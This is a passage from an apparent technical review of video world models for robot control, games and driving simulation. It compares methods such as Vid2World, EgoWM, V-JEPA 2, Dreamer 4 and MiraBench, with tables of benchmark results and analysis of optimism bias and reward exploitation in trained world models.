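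Guidance would distort probabilities even without the ice. If an action succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the average success rate over all actions is 50 per cent, the same formula raises the action's success rate to about 81 per cent. Anyone measuring success rates in a guided model should therefore check them against real trials.

### Vid2World against other models

Huang and colleagues trained on a lot of labelled data in some of their tests: 82,851 robot episodes from the RT-1 dataset, about 87 hours of the game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, and four-fifths of the videos in the 40-hour RECON dataset.

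| Test | Model | FVD | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 robot | Ordinary fine-tuning with actions, whole clip | 24.2 | 25.6 |
| RT-1 robot | Vid2World, whole clip | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| RT-1 robot | Vid2World, frame by frame | 18.5 | 24.6 |
| *Counter-Strike* | DIAMOND, high-quality setting | 368.5 | 18.3 |
| *Counter-Strike* | Vid2World | 106.6 | 18.7 |
| RECON | Navigation World Models | 31.2 | 15.3 |
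| RECON | Vid2World | 59.4 | 16.1 |

The three robot models use the same pretrained generator. Ordinary fine-tuning came within 0.2 decibels of the whole-clip Vid2World, so the main benefit of the conversion is that a user can choose each action after seeing the previous frame. Working this way lowers the score by 1.2 decibels.

DIAMOND is a game world model that does not start from a generator trained on web video. Vid2World's frames are far more realistic than DIAMOND's by FVD, but its PSNR is only 0.4 decibels higher. The comparison with Navigation World Models (NWM) on RECON is harder to interpret because NWM can directly predict a frame four seconds ahead, while Vid2World has to generate 16 frames in sequence and accumulates errors along the way.

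Huang and colleagues also used Vid2World to test three versions of a drawer-closing policy, saved at the start of training, 15 per cent of the way through and at the end. People judged 50 generated attempts by each version, and the results closely tracked the real success rates. This is encouraging, but versions so far apart in training are easier to rank than two good policies.

### EgoWM on wheels and on a humanoid

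For navigation, Bagchi and colleagues trained EgoWM on three labelled datasets, including RECON. NWM used these and a fourth. When predicting sixteen frames ahead, NWM scored 33.4 on structural consistency, compared with 47.5 for EgoWM with Cosmos, 49.7 with Wan and 55.2 with SVD. EgoWM also needed about an eighth of NWM's training compute, not counting the compute used to pretrain the generators.

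The improvement nearly disappeared in planning. Each model evaluated 120 straight-line routes towards a goal image, and the average error of the chosen route was 3.25 for NWM and 3.13 for the best version of EgoWM. Bagchi and colleagues attribute the small difference to the test, because choosing among closely spaced straight routes leaves little room for a better model to help.

The humanoid data comes from the robot maker 1X. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), who use 1X recordings in *RoboJEPA*, count about 90 hours of them. On four handling tasks held out of training, people watched EgoWM's own video of its planned movements and judged that between 60 and 100 per cent succeeded. A plan that exploited an error in the model would therefore also have counted as a success. The model also made errors in the other direction, since only 75 per cent of human demonstrations of picking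 an object from a pile appeared to succeed when it replayed them.

### Pretrained and untrained starting weights

None of these comparisons isolates the contribution of web video, because the rival models also differ in design, size or training data. Isolating it requires training the same network twice on the same labelled recordings, once from the pretrained weights and once from random ones. Both papers include such a test.

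Vid2World reports a PSNR of 23.9 decibels on robot video for the pretrained model and 8.3 for the same model without pretraining. Two images of unrelated random pixels would score about 7.8, so the model without pretraining had evidently not learned to generate recognisable images after 30,000 steps, less than a third of the training that Huang and colleagues gave their main model. The result shows that pretraining saves a great deal of training, but it does not show how far behind the model without pretraining would be if both trained until they stopped improving.

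EgoWM's comparison is more informative because its untrained model produced usable video. The table gives results for SVD predicting humanoid navigation. DreamSim measures visual difference, so lower is better.

| Frames ahead | Pretrained: structure / DreamSim | Untrained: structure / DreamSim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.6 / 0.07 | 69.7 / 0.15 |
| 4 | 66.4 / 0.09 | 56.0 / 0.20 |
| 8 | 50.3 / 0.13 | 40.0 / 0.30 |
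| 16 | 34.4 / 0.18 | 21.6 / 0.40 |

Pretraining more than halved the difference in appearance however far ahead the models predicted. Its effect on structure was smaller at first and grew in later frames. Two frames ahead, the model without pretraining had 92 per cent of the pretrained model's structure score, so it learned most of the immediate response to a command from labelled recordings alone. Sixteen frames ahead, it had 63 per cent.

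Over short distances, the generator's design mattered about as much as pretraining. At two and four frames, SVD without pretraining scored higher on structure than the pretrained Cosmos, probably because Cosmos compresses time. Some of the benefit of pretraining may come from still images, which SVD's developers trained it on before video. Neither paper varies the number of labelled hours both with and without pretraining, which would show how many hours of robot data the web video replaces.

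### Familiar actions in unfamiliar scenes

Most of these tests replay recorded actions from the same datasets as the training actions. Huang and colleagues split the robot episodes at random, so the robot makes much the same movements for the same purposes in the test episodes as in the training episodes. A model can do well on such a test partly by learning what the operators usually do.

EgoWM's most striking demonstrations apply familiar actions to unfamiliar scenes. Given a painting of a room, the model generates a walk through it. Given a painting of a table, it shows a humanoid arm reaching for a painted apple, using movements from a held-out 1X recording. This is impressive evidence that the generator keeps its knowledge of scenes after the controls are added, although the painted scene sometimes becomes photographic. However, a painted scene has no known correct outcome against which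 to check the model's prediction of a clumsy reach.

Huang and colleagues tried random key presses in *Counter-Strike*, in a version of Genie's controllability test. PSNR was 18 per cent higher with the real actions than with random ones for Vid2World, and 49 to 53 per cent higher for DIAMOND. Huang and colleagues noticed that DIAMOND's pictures deteriorated under random actions, which inflates the difference. The test cannot separate this deterioration from a response to the controls, so DIAMOND's larger difference does not establish that it is more controllable.

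Vid2World's visible failures mostly involve contact and rare objects. In one robot clip, the arm moves correctly but the model fails to show the gripper holding a green bag. In another, the object in the gripper turns into one more common in the training data.

### Predicting features with V-JEPA 2

All the models above generate pictures. Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) argue in *V-JEPA 2* that a planner doesn't need pictures. Their method predicts features, which are the numbers an encoder network produces to represent an image or video.

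The first stage trains an encoder with 1 billion parameters on more than a million hours of web video and a million images. Training hides patches of a clip, and a predictor estimates the features of the hidden patches from the visible ones. This task would be trivial if the encoder gave every patch the same features. To prevent that, the target features come from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first's, and the error signal does not pass through this copy.

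Assran and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train a new 300-million-parameter network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the next frame's features from past features, the arm's position and the action. They train it on less than 62 hours of the DROID robot recordings. They call this video "unlabeled" because it has no task or success labels, but the recordings do include the arm's measured position, and the change in position between frames serves as the action. The recordings also include failed attempts, which many robot datasets lack.

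To plan, the user supplies an image of the goal. The planner looks for the actions whose predicted features are closest to the goal's features z_g:

minimise ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

P is the predictor, s is the arm's current position, and z is the current features. The search, called the cross-entropy method, draws hundreds of random action sequences, keeps the best, and draws the next round from a distribution fitted to those. In one example, the planner selected a movement of about 5 centimetres in the right direction, when the correct movement was 10 centimetres. Replanning after each action can make up for this underestimate.

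Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations, which they had trained further on all of DROID. Each figure in the table combines ten trials per laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 15% / 0% | 65% / 25% |
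| Carry a cup / a box | 15% / 70% | 75% / 75% |
| Pick and place a cup / a box | 15% / 10% | 80% / 65% |

These trials are a stronger test than replaying recordings, because the planner chose its own actions and the real robot determined the outcome. Two intermediate images, supplied along with the final one, made pick-and-place easier. They showed the object in the gripper and then near its destination. Limiting the planner to movements of up to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were rare in training, also made the task easier.

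The camera's position also mattered, because the model has to work out from the picture which way "left" is for the robot, often without the robot's base in view. Assran and colleagues tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked for all the experiments. A laboratory copying the system would need to repeat that search or train with more varied camera positions.

### More robot data in RoboJEPA

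Zholus and colleagues' *RoboJEPA*, Meta's successor to V-JEPA 2-AC, uses a newer frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, and predictors with up to 8 billion parameters. It also uses 6,692 hours of action-labelled data from 12 kinds of robot, more than a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC. The improvement therefore comes largely from more action-labelled data, which the method was supposed to need little of.

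The prediction error falls with the amount of computation C used in training, following

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation and A, α and γ are fitted constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models closely. The largest models were already near E, so more computation alone would not help much with the same data and training method. All the predictors share one encoder, so the curve does not show what more web video would bring.

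Models with lower error usually planned better in simulation. But when the arm had to go round an obstacle, small models often beat larger ones that had lower error. Larger models did consistently better on this task only after Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. Pushing an object took the most computation, and no model managed it with less than about 10²² operations.

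On a real robot arm, the largest RoboJEPA model grasped objects in 67 per cent of trials, lifted them in 50 per cent, and picked and placed them in 27 per cent. V-JEPA 2-AC's pick-and-place figures are much higher, but RoboJEPA received only the final image and had to find the intermediate steps itself.

### Pixels or features

One argument for predicting features instead of pixels is that features can leave out unpredictable, irrelevant details, such as the position of each blade of grass. A network that must predict every pixel uses capacity on these details. Similarly, in the earlier result on latent actions, a better encoder shrinks the background's share of the error.

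Speed is the more practical argument. Assran and colleagues adapted a Cosmos video generator to DROID and planned with it on the same graphics card as V-JEPA 2-AC. Planning one action took four minutes with Cosmos, using 80 candidates per round, and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, using 800, so V-JEPA 2-AC was about 150 times faster per candidate. Cosmos succeeded in 80 per cent of reaching trials but no pick-and-place trials, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80 per cent of pick-and-place trials with a cup and 50 per cent with a box. Since the planner tested only a tenth as many candidates per round with Cosmos, the failures may be due more to the smaller search than to bad predictions.

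Supporters of generated video can reply that details that seem irrelevant may matter for a later task. An encoder trained before anyone has chosen the task may discard the millimetre between a gripper and a cup's rim. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), who also work on feature prediction, raise a related objection in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*. They argue that predicting features does not by itself encourage the encoder to keep what control requires. They add two training tasks, inferring the action and matching the robot's physical state, and reach 87 to 98 per cent success on two object-moving benchmarks. Both training tasks need recorded data from the robot, so they cannot be used on web video.

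*Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that planning with V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 20 per cent of simulated tasks that involved rotating an object and in none that involved placing one. The paper's own model, which organises features by object, succeeded in 83 per cent of the rotation tasks and 77 per cent of the placing tasks. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor also improved results substantially, so the original features must have contained more useful information than V-JEPA 2.1's initial scores suggest.

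Generated images also have uses that features don't. A robot policy that takes camera images can be tested only in a model that produces images, and a person can spot physical errors in them, such as a cup passing through a table. Zholus and colleagues trained a decoder to turn RoboJEPA's features into video, but the decoder fills in three of every four frames itself, so a convincing clip may contain detail that the world model didn't predict.

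The two approaches overlap, because most video generators already work on compressed codes and turn them into pixels at the end. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) trains these codes to be predictable as well as to reconstruct the picture. The resulting codes did better in tests with three robot policies, although with ten sampling steps the overall difference could have been chance (p = 0.076). Features currently have the advantage for planning, mainly because searching over them takes little compute. No study here compares the two approaches using the same data, network size and search, so the claim about wasted capacity is still open.

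### The Waymo World Model

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes the best-known industrial case, a simulator built on Genie 3 for testing Waymo's driverless cars. It has to generate images because the driving system it tests takes sensor data as input. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data (distance measurements from the cars' laser scanners) along with camera images. Engineers control the simulator with driving inputs, text, and a layout that sets the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

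Waymo has plenty of action-labelled data, since its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously, but it lacks recordings of rare events. Its simulations include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant, which it says were made possible by the varied video used to train Genie 3. Web video supplies these scenes, and Waymo's own vehicles can supply examples of steering and braking.

Waymo also uses the model for counterfactual driving, for instance to test whether a car that yielded could safely have gone ahead. Simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene in 3D produce visible errors when the new route is too far from the original, because the cameras did not record parts of the scene. Waymo says its model stays realistic and consistent. This is useful, but it also removes a warning sign, because the parts of the scene that the model invents look as realistic as the recorded parts.

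Waymo gives no measurements of accuracy, and according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, it shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The yielding question is hard to answer because the other driver may brake, swerve or keep going. If an engineer sets that driver's behaviour in the layout, the simulation shows what would happen given that response, but other evidence is needed to tell whether a real driver would respond that way.

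## Reinforcement learning experiments

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. The reward is a score for what happened, such as 1 if the agent opens a drawer and 0 if it doesn't.

Researchers have combined reinforcement learning with world models in three ways. Some pretrain a model on video and then let an agent practise in the environment itself, usually a simulator or game. Others train a policy entirely inside a finished world model. Still others use reinforcement learning to train the world model, rewarding it for following commands. Only practice in the environment produces new evidence about what actions do, because the agent records its own commands and their real results.

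### Video pretraining before practice

An agent that starts from scratch spends much of its training learning what its surroundings look like and how things move. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Pre-Training from Videos* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduces APV, a method that tries to teach the agent this beforehand. APV builds on DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model from its own experience and trains its policy on the futures the model predicts.

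APV first trains a network to predict video without actions. At each step t, the network summarises the current frame o and its previous summary in a short code z. For practice, APV stacks a second network on top, whose state s also depends on the agent's last action a:

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, oₜ)

sₜ ~ q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, zₜ)

The agent imagines the future using only the upper network, which learns to predict the next s from the current s and an action. The video thus provides good summaries, but the agent learns the effects of its actions from its own practice. Seo and colleagues also tried loading the pretrained weights into an ordinary action-conditioned model. That agent did little better than DreamerV2, apparently because further training quickly erased what the model had learned from video.

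The pretraining set had 4,950 videos of simulated robot arms performing 99 tasks. The agent then practised six tasks from Meta-world, a different simulated benchmark, for 250,000 steps each. APV succeeded 95.4 per cent of the time and DreamerV2 67.9 per cent. Part of this gain came from a bonus that APV gives the agent for unfamiliar behaviour, which helped even without pretraining. Without the bonus, pretraining still raised the success rate by more than 10 per cent. Transferring only the parts that encode and decode images worked less well than transferring everything, so the agent benefited from the motion in the videos as well as their appearance.

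Real video was harder to use. APV's network could not fit Something-Something, a large collection of clips of people handling objects, and pretraining on 1,500 of the clips brought no clear benefit. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-training Contextualized World Models with In-the-wild Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, attributed this to the variety of backgrounds and textures. Their model, ContextWM, gives the network that draws each frame direct access to another frame from the same clip. That frame already shows details such as a kitchen background or a cup's colour, so z only has to encode what changes.

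This separation could leave information the agent needs out of its state. For example, a drawer that stays still throughout a clip might appear only in the extra frame. ContextWM therefore also trains the state to predict the task's reward, which depends on where the drawer is.

After pretraining on 193,000 Something-Something video clips, ContextWM learned faster than a plain model on five of the six Meta-world tasks. The plain model gained almost nothing from the same clips. It outperformed DreamerV2 mainly because of the exploration bonus. Pretraining also helped ContextWM in simulated walking and driving.

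The amount and subject of the video mattered less than one might expect. On Meta-world, 1,500 clips worked almost as well as all 193,000, perhaps because the collection covers only 174 kinds of interaction. For the driving agent, 120 hours of real driving video were no better than clips of people handling objects. The walking agents, however, did worse after pretraining on laboratory recordings of human poses than with no pretraining.

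In games, the video can match the task much more closely. Ye, Zhang and colleagues tested FICC on Atari in *Become a Proficient Player with Limited Data through Watching Pure Videos*. FICC learns latent actions with a codebook, along with a network that predicts their results. After 50,000 steps of practice, its mean score was 118.4 per cent of human performance, which was 85.6 per cent higher than that of EfficientZero, a similar agent without pretraining. The median was only 36.0 per cent, so very high scores in a few games must have raised the mean. According to Wu and colleagues, the pretraining data came from existing datasets of Atari play, so "pure videos" here means game recordings with the actions left out, not clips from the open web.

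*Local Motion Matters* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) introduces DRP, a newer method that is meant to reduce the effect of differences between human and robot bodies. The paper argues that small pieces of motion transfer better than whole-body movements. For example, a tennis player's arm may swing upward much as a robot's leg does, although their bodies have little in common. DRP finds the person in a clip, tracks points on the body, and cuts out a patch of optical flow around each moving point. It condenses the patches at each moment into one code, which a world model uses like an action. When the agent starts practising, another network takes in the real controls.

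DRP learned faster than ContextWM, APV and two other pretrained methods, all of which used the same clips. It also learned to turn a dial, the one Meta-world task that ContextWM had failed to learn. Wang and colleagues then removed the pretrained dynamics model from DRP and from ContextWM to see how much it contributed to each method's performance. The table gives the average reward per episode and its standard deviation.

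| Method | Walker Run | Hopper Stand |
|---|---|---|
| DRP | 681 ± 39 | 796 ± 114 |
| DRP without pretrained dynamics | 613 ± 45 | 708 ± 106 |
| ContextWM | 595 ± 67 | 634 ± 128 |
| ContextWM without pretrained dynamics | 586 ± 61 | 628 ± 134 |

ContextWM's performance barely dropped, which suggests that it transferred mostly appearance from human video. DRP's performance dropped more. The drop on the walking task is fairly clear, but with about five runs per version, the drop on the hopping task could be due to chance. DRP also relies on pretrained tools for finding people, tracking points and measuring optical flow, so it benefits from data that the competing methods did not have.

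### Practising inside the world model

Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4, their Minecraft agent, by letting it practise inside its world model, which they call imagination training.

They first train the world model, then add a policy that imitates the recorded players and a reward predictor that detects when the agent has completed one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. For imagination training, they freeze the main network and update only two small output networks, or heads. The policy head chooses actions, and the value head estimates future reward.

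Each imagined game starts from a recorded moment. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward about 11.5 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. Training then adjusts the policy π to minimise

L = −½ · mean₊[ln π(a | s)] + ½ · mean₋[ln π(a | s)] + 0.3 · KL(π ‖ π_prior)

Here mean₊ averages over the imagined steps that went at least as well as the value head predicted, and mean₋ over those that went worse. The first two terms make the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

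In the last term, π_prior is a frozen copy of the imitating policy. The term penalises the agent for moving away from the players' behaviour, especially towards actions they rarely took. With two possible actions, raising the probability of one from 30 to 50 per cent gives a KL divergence of 0.09, while raising it from 1 to 50 per cent gives 1.61. Hafner and colleagues use the penalty to keep behaviour reasonable. It also keeps the agent near actions that the recordings cover, where the causal theory gives more reason to trust the model.

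Two other precautions help prevent optimistic predictions. The policy learns by imitating clips in which the player completed a task, but the world model learns only from clips drawn evenly from all the gameplay. The world model also doesn't receive the task as an input, because it might then learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find one.

Hafner and colleagues tested the agent before and after imagination training in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game.

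| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Both agents share the same world model and recordings, so the comparison isolates the effect of imagined practice. This practice helped most with the hardest items, and it cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The diamond result is based on only seven successes, but a difference of seven to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

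Learning to predict the game had already made the policy much better at playing it before any imagined practice. A policy that imitated the same players without starting from the world model made an iron pickaxe in only 0.6 per cent of episodes.

People also tested Dreamer 4's world model by playing inside it. They completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After a player had placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in a large structure that the player had not built. One would expect this from a model that predicts what players usually do next. But Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

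Hafner and colleagues trained this world model on fully labelled data and took the rewards from a log of game events. Their experiment with hidden labels measured the accuracy of predicted frames, not the success of an agent, so it does not show whether 100 labelled hours would be enough for imagination training. Ordinary video also lacks an event log. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes some substitutes, including judging the frames with a vision-language model.

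Imagined practice cannot correct the world model's mistakes. In Minecraft, for example, a bed explodes if a player tries to sleep in it in the Nether. If the model predicts that sleeping there is safe, the policy may learn to do it, and further imagined practice will not help because the model will not generate the explosion.

### Rewarding a world model for following commands

Reinforcement learning can also train the world model itself. Ye, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-Training*, call their method RLIR. They give a Minecraft world model a starting frame and 15 commands, and an inverse dynamics model then infers the actions from the generated video. The reward is the share of steps on which the inferred action â matches the commanded action a:

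R = (number of steps with â = a) / n

The world model generates several videos for the same commands. Training makes the videos with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. For example, if four videos match 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the commands, training favours the last two. About 1,000 training samples were enough.

Ye and colleagues used VPT's inverse model, so their method still depends on about 2,000 hours of labelled play. They applied the method to two kinds of world model. MineWorld predicts a frame as a sequence of tokens, and NFD is a diffusion model. The F1 score combines the share of inferred actions that were correct with the share of commanded actions that the inverse model detected, and a perfect score is 1.

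| World model | Parameters | F1, before / after | PSNR in decibels, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineWorld | 300 million | 0.70 / 0.77 | 15.13 / 15.58 |
| MineWorld | 700 million | 0.70 / 0.81 | 15.32 / 15.78 |
| MineWorld | 1.2 billion | 0.76 / 0.81 | 15.69 / 15.99 |
| NFD | 310 million | 0.69 / 0.76 | 16.46 / 17.38 |
| NFD | 774 million | 0.77 / 0.83 | 16.95 / 17.48 |
| Real video | – | 0.87 | – |

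Ye and colleagues put the improvement in following actions at 5 to 10 per cent. The F1 scores came from an inverse model, apparently the same one that supplied the rewards, so a rise in F1 could mean that the world model had learned to score well with that particular network. The rise in PSNR is more convincing, though small, because PSNR compares the generated frames with the recorded ones. People also preferred the videos made after RLIR, but they judged only ten per model.

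A world model can exploit flaws in the inverse model. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the inverse model recognises an attack on a tree partly from the cracks in the trunk. A world model could earn reward by drawing cracks even when the player is too far away to hit the tree. Real video scores 0.87 because the inverse model makes mistakes, so a generated video that scored much higher would be suspicious. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), another survey, warns that when video is labelled with inferred actions, errors accumulate at the edges of the data, where a world model most needs reliable labels. The warning applies equally to rewards.

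Even the best possible inverse model could encourage optimism bias. Suppose the command "open" works on 70 per cent of doors and the rest are jammed. A jammed door looks the same as a door that nobody touched, so the inverse model infers that the player did nothing. An accurate world model then receives an average reward of 0.7, while one that predicts every door will open receives 1.

Ye and colleagues removed clips with static scenes because the inverse model could not handle them. Removing them avoids penalizing the world model for correctly showing a jammed door, but the model also gets no reward for handling such cases correctly. A penalty for departing from the original world model could limit the bias. In their MineWorld tests, such a penalty brought measurable gains only for small models.

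RLVR-World, another method from 2025, rewards a generated video for resembling the recorded one. This would penalise a video in which a door opened when the real one stayed shut, but it works only for recorded actions. In Ye and colleagues' tests, this reward hardly changed F1, and the world model learned to darken its frames because some of the training clips were dark. The tests show that a world model can exploit a reward in practice, but a rival team ran them on Minecraft, so they do not show how well RLVR-World works elsewhere.

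According to *VeriTouch* (2026), *EVA* (2026) uses an inverse model to infer the robot's movements from a generated video, then rewards smooth movements that stay within limits on velocity and acceleration. This should discourage videos in which the arm jumps across the table, but it doesn't establish that the movement would have the result shown, because a smooth reach can still miss the cup. *VeriTouch* screens the generated images and touch readings before its inverse model infers actions.

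An inverse model is a safer way to evaluate a world model that wasn't trained to improve the inverse model's scores. *MultiWorld* (2026), a model of multi-player games and teams of robots, uses an inverse model only for evaluation. The scores may still be wrong for unusual actions, because the inverse model learned from the same dataset as the world model.

### What interaction adds to recordings

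When an agent practises in the real environment, its choices depend only on its own observations and chance. If the world model receives the same observations, private knowledge cannot confound those choices. The agent can also try actions that nobody took in the recordings. *Agentic World Modeling* describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot learned intuitive physics by poking objects and predicting each poke from the change it caused.

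The agent can also choose which actions would be most informative. APV's bonus is a simple form of this active data collection. It is larger when a summary of five consecutive steps is further from its nearest match in the agent's stored experience. Seo and colleagues found that the bonus raised success both with and without video pretraining. They compared agents after the same number of steps, so the improvement came from what the agents tried rather than from more practice.

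This comparison isolates the value of exploring more widely, but not the value of interaction itself, because every agent interacted. The other pretraining experiments don't isolate the value of interaction either. They give all agents equal practice and vary the video or the method, so they measure what the video contributes.

According to Hafner and colleagues, VPT's imitation policy for Minecraft rarely got as far as a wooden pickaxe. After another 194,000 hours of reinforcement learning in the game, it obtained diamonds and diamond pickaxes. Practice in the game clearly helped, but it also brought a reward and much more data. More recordings of skilled players might have provided some of the same benefit.

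Dreamer 3, an earlier agent, found diamonds after 1,400 hours of practice without any human recordings, although it had a simpler way to craft items. Dreamer 4 did not practice in the game at all. The two agents differ too much for us to tell from them how many hours of recordings one hour of practice is worth.

Corrective data might give much of the benefit with less practice, because the agent would practise only where it or its model goes wrong. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of it to Dreamer 4 but have not tested this. TACO, a robot method that *VeriTouch* describes, does part of this. It finds moments in real attempts when the robot nearly failed, and a world model generates short clips of possible recoveries. An inverse model then labels the clips for training. The real attempts show where the policy is weak, but the recoveries are only predictions until the robot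 tries them.

A better test of interaction would start from several copies of one world model and give each the same number of new labelled steps. One copy would receive more demonstrations, another random actions, and another actions that the agent chose. Comparing the first two would show how much the model gains from actions that skilled people avoid, and comparing the last two would show how much it gains when actions are chosen well. The researchers would then need to test every copy's predictions on the same imposed actions, because an agent's success also depends on how well it uses its model. None of the experiments above includes all of these steps.

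### Changing the action but not the luck

Learning what an action does can take many trials if chance has a large effect on the outcome. Suppose a drone arrives 2 seconds sooner on average if it turns early rather than late, but wind gusts make its arrival time vary with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. An engineer would need about 390 flights of each kind to detect the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. If the engineer could replay the same gusts exactly, and turning early always saved 2 seconds, one flight of each kind would show the difference.

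Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, use this idea to train what they call counterfactual world models. They write the next state as

x′ = f(x, a, u)

where x is the current state, a is the action and u stands for everything random, such as the gusts. An ordinary world model receives x and a, so it also has to learn how u varies. A counterfactual world model additionally receives a record of what actually happened. It predicts how the outcome would have differed under another action with the same u, and can use the record to infer much of what the wind did.

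The most direct training data is a pair of transitions with different actions but the same u, which a simulator can produce by reusing its random numbers. Kim and colleagues prove that a model trained on N pairs has an expected error of at most (1 + log |Ω|)/N, where |Ω| is the number of candidate models, one of which must be correct, and the error is the distance between the predicted and true distributions. An ordinary model trained on 2N separate transitions also has to learn the distribution of u, so its worst-case error is larger if u has enough possible values. Both models receive the same number of transitions, so this comparison isolates the value of pairing. It does not compare interaction with passive video, because all the transitions include actions.

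When pairs are unavailable, Kim and colleagues start with an ordinary diffusion world model trained on action-labelled data. They run its generation process backwards to find the noise that would produce the recorded outcome, then generate again from the same noise with a different action. They prove that the new outcome is exact if the process is reversible and the model's only error is in the distribution of the noise. However, if the alternative action never appears in the training data, this procedure cannot determine its effect.

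The policy is trained by comparing the reward an agent received with the rewards predicted for other actions under the same random conditions. In the reported experiments, counterfactual models were easier to learn and led to better policies when the effects of actions were easier to predict than the rest of the environment.

Outside a simulator, even experiments cannot fully determine these counterfactuals. Suppose early and late turns each succeed on half of all flights. They might succeed in the same gusts or in opposite ones, and nobody can fly both turns through the same gust to find out. Kim and colleagues show that either assumption gives the correct policy update on average, but the assumption affects how noisy the updates are. Subtracting one result from the other cancels the noise from the gusts if the two turns succeed in the same ones, and amplifies it if they succeed in opposite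 ones.

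## Tests on failing and counterfactual actions

Most scores in the preceding sections come from replaying recorded actions, so a model that ignores the actions it is given and always shows the usual outcome can do well. In the cup example, it would match 90 per cent of replays but be wrong about every movement that misses. Measures of picture quality wouldn't reveal the error, because the rising cup can look real.

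A better test is to start from one scene, change the action, run it on a robot or in a simulator, and compare the outcome with the model's prediction.

### How a model comes to ignore its commands

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, describe a success-biased world model as the product of two factors:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) · p_residual(video | scene, action)

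The prior is what usually happens in such a scene, and the residual is what the model has learned about the action. Suppose 95 per cent of training attempts succeeded, so the prior odds of success are 19 to 1, and the command for a bad grasp shifts the odds towards failure by a factor of 10. The model will still show success about 66 per cent of the time.

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the training data may not require a model to use the action. Suppose every situation x in the data appears with only one action, π(x). Then for any predictor f(x, a), the predictor h(x) = f(x, π(x)) ignores the action and fits the data equally well. A trained network may still learn to use the action, because it can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones.

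### Actions designed to fail

MiraBench, the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, alters successful robot actions in six ways:

- Weak grip halves the hand's commands from 40 per cent of the way through the clip.
- Premature release cuts the hand's commands to 2 per cent while the robot is carrying the object.
- Carry slip moves the hand's commands forward in time, so that the hand opens before the arm arrives.
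- Contact oscillation shakes both arms during contact.
- Wrist tilt turns both wrists by 0.8 radians, or 46 degrees.
- Approach overshoot enlarges the arm's movement by 30 per cent, so that the hand passes the object.

Models that take text receive a description of the failure instead, such as an attempt to lift an apple with a grip of only 0.1 newtons. A vision-language model then checks seven late frames of the generated video for visible failure, and the majority result is used. Optimism bias is the share of failing actions for which the generated video shows success, and failure preservation is the remaining share. The table lists nine of the 12 configurations tested.

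| Model | Input | Tasks completed with normal actions | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | Commands | 14% | 48.7% |
| The same, post-trained on the GR-1 robot | Commands | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | Commands | 18% | 12.8% |
| The same, post-trained on GR-1 | Commands | 92% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 2 billion parameters | Commands | 68% | 17.5% |
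| Cosmos-GR1, 14 billion parameters | Commands | 54% | 15.4% |
| Wan 2.1 | Text | 58% | 87.2% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96% | 56.4% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 35.9% |

All six models that take robot commands missed more than half of the failures. Post-training on successful recordings taught the smaller DreamDojo to complete tasks but raised its optimism from 51 to 77 per cent. The larger versions were no better, at 87 per cent.

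These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest, because nearly all of them match fractions of 39. The drop from 48.7 to 23.1 per cent probably means 9 failures preserved instead of 19. Wan 2.1's high score may be due to poor video, since human raters in a pilot study judged only 7 per cent of its clips physically plausible, and a model that can't depict success can't show a failing action succeeding. The results for the DreamDojo versions without post-training are also hard to interpret. The smaller one completed 14 per cent of tasks when given correct actions, yet counted as optimistic for 51 per cent of failing ones. The evaluator checks whether the altered video still matches the normal one, so a model that responds to neither command may count as optimistic without showing a success.

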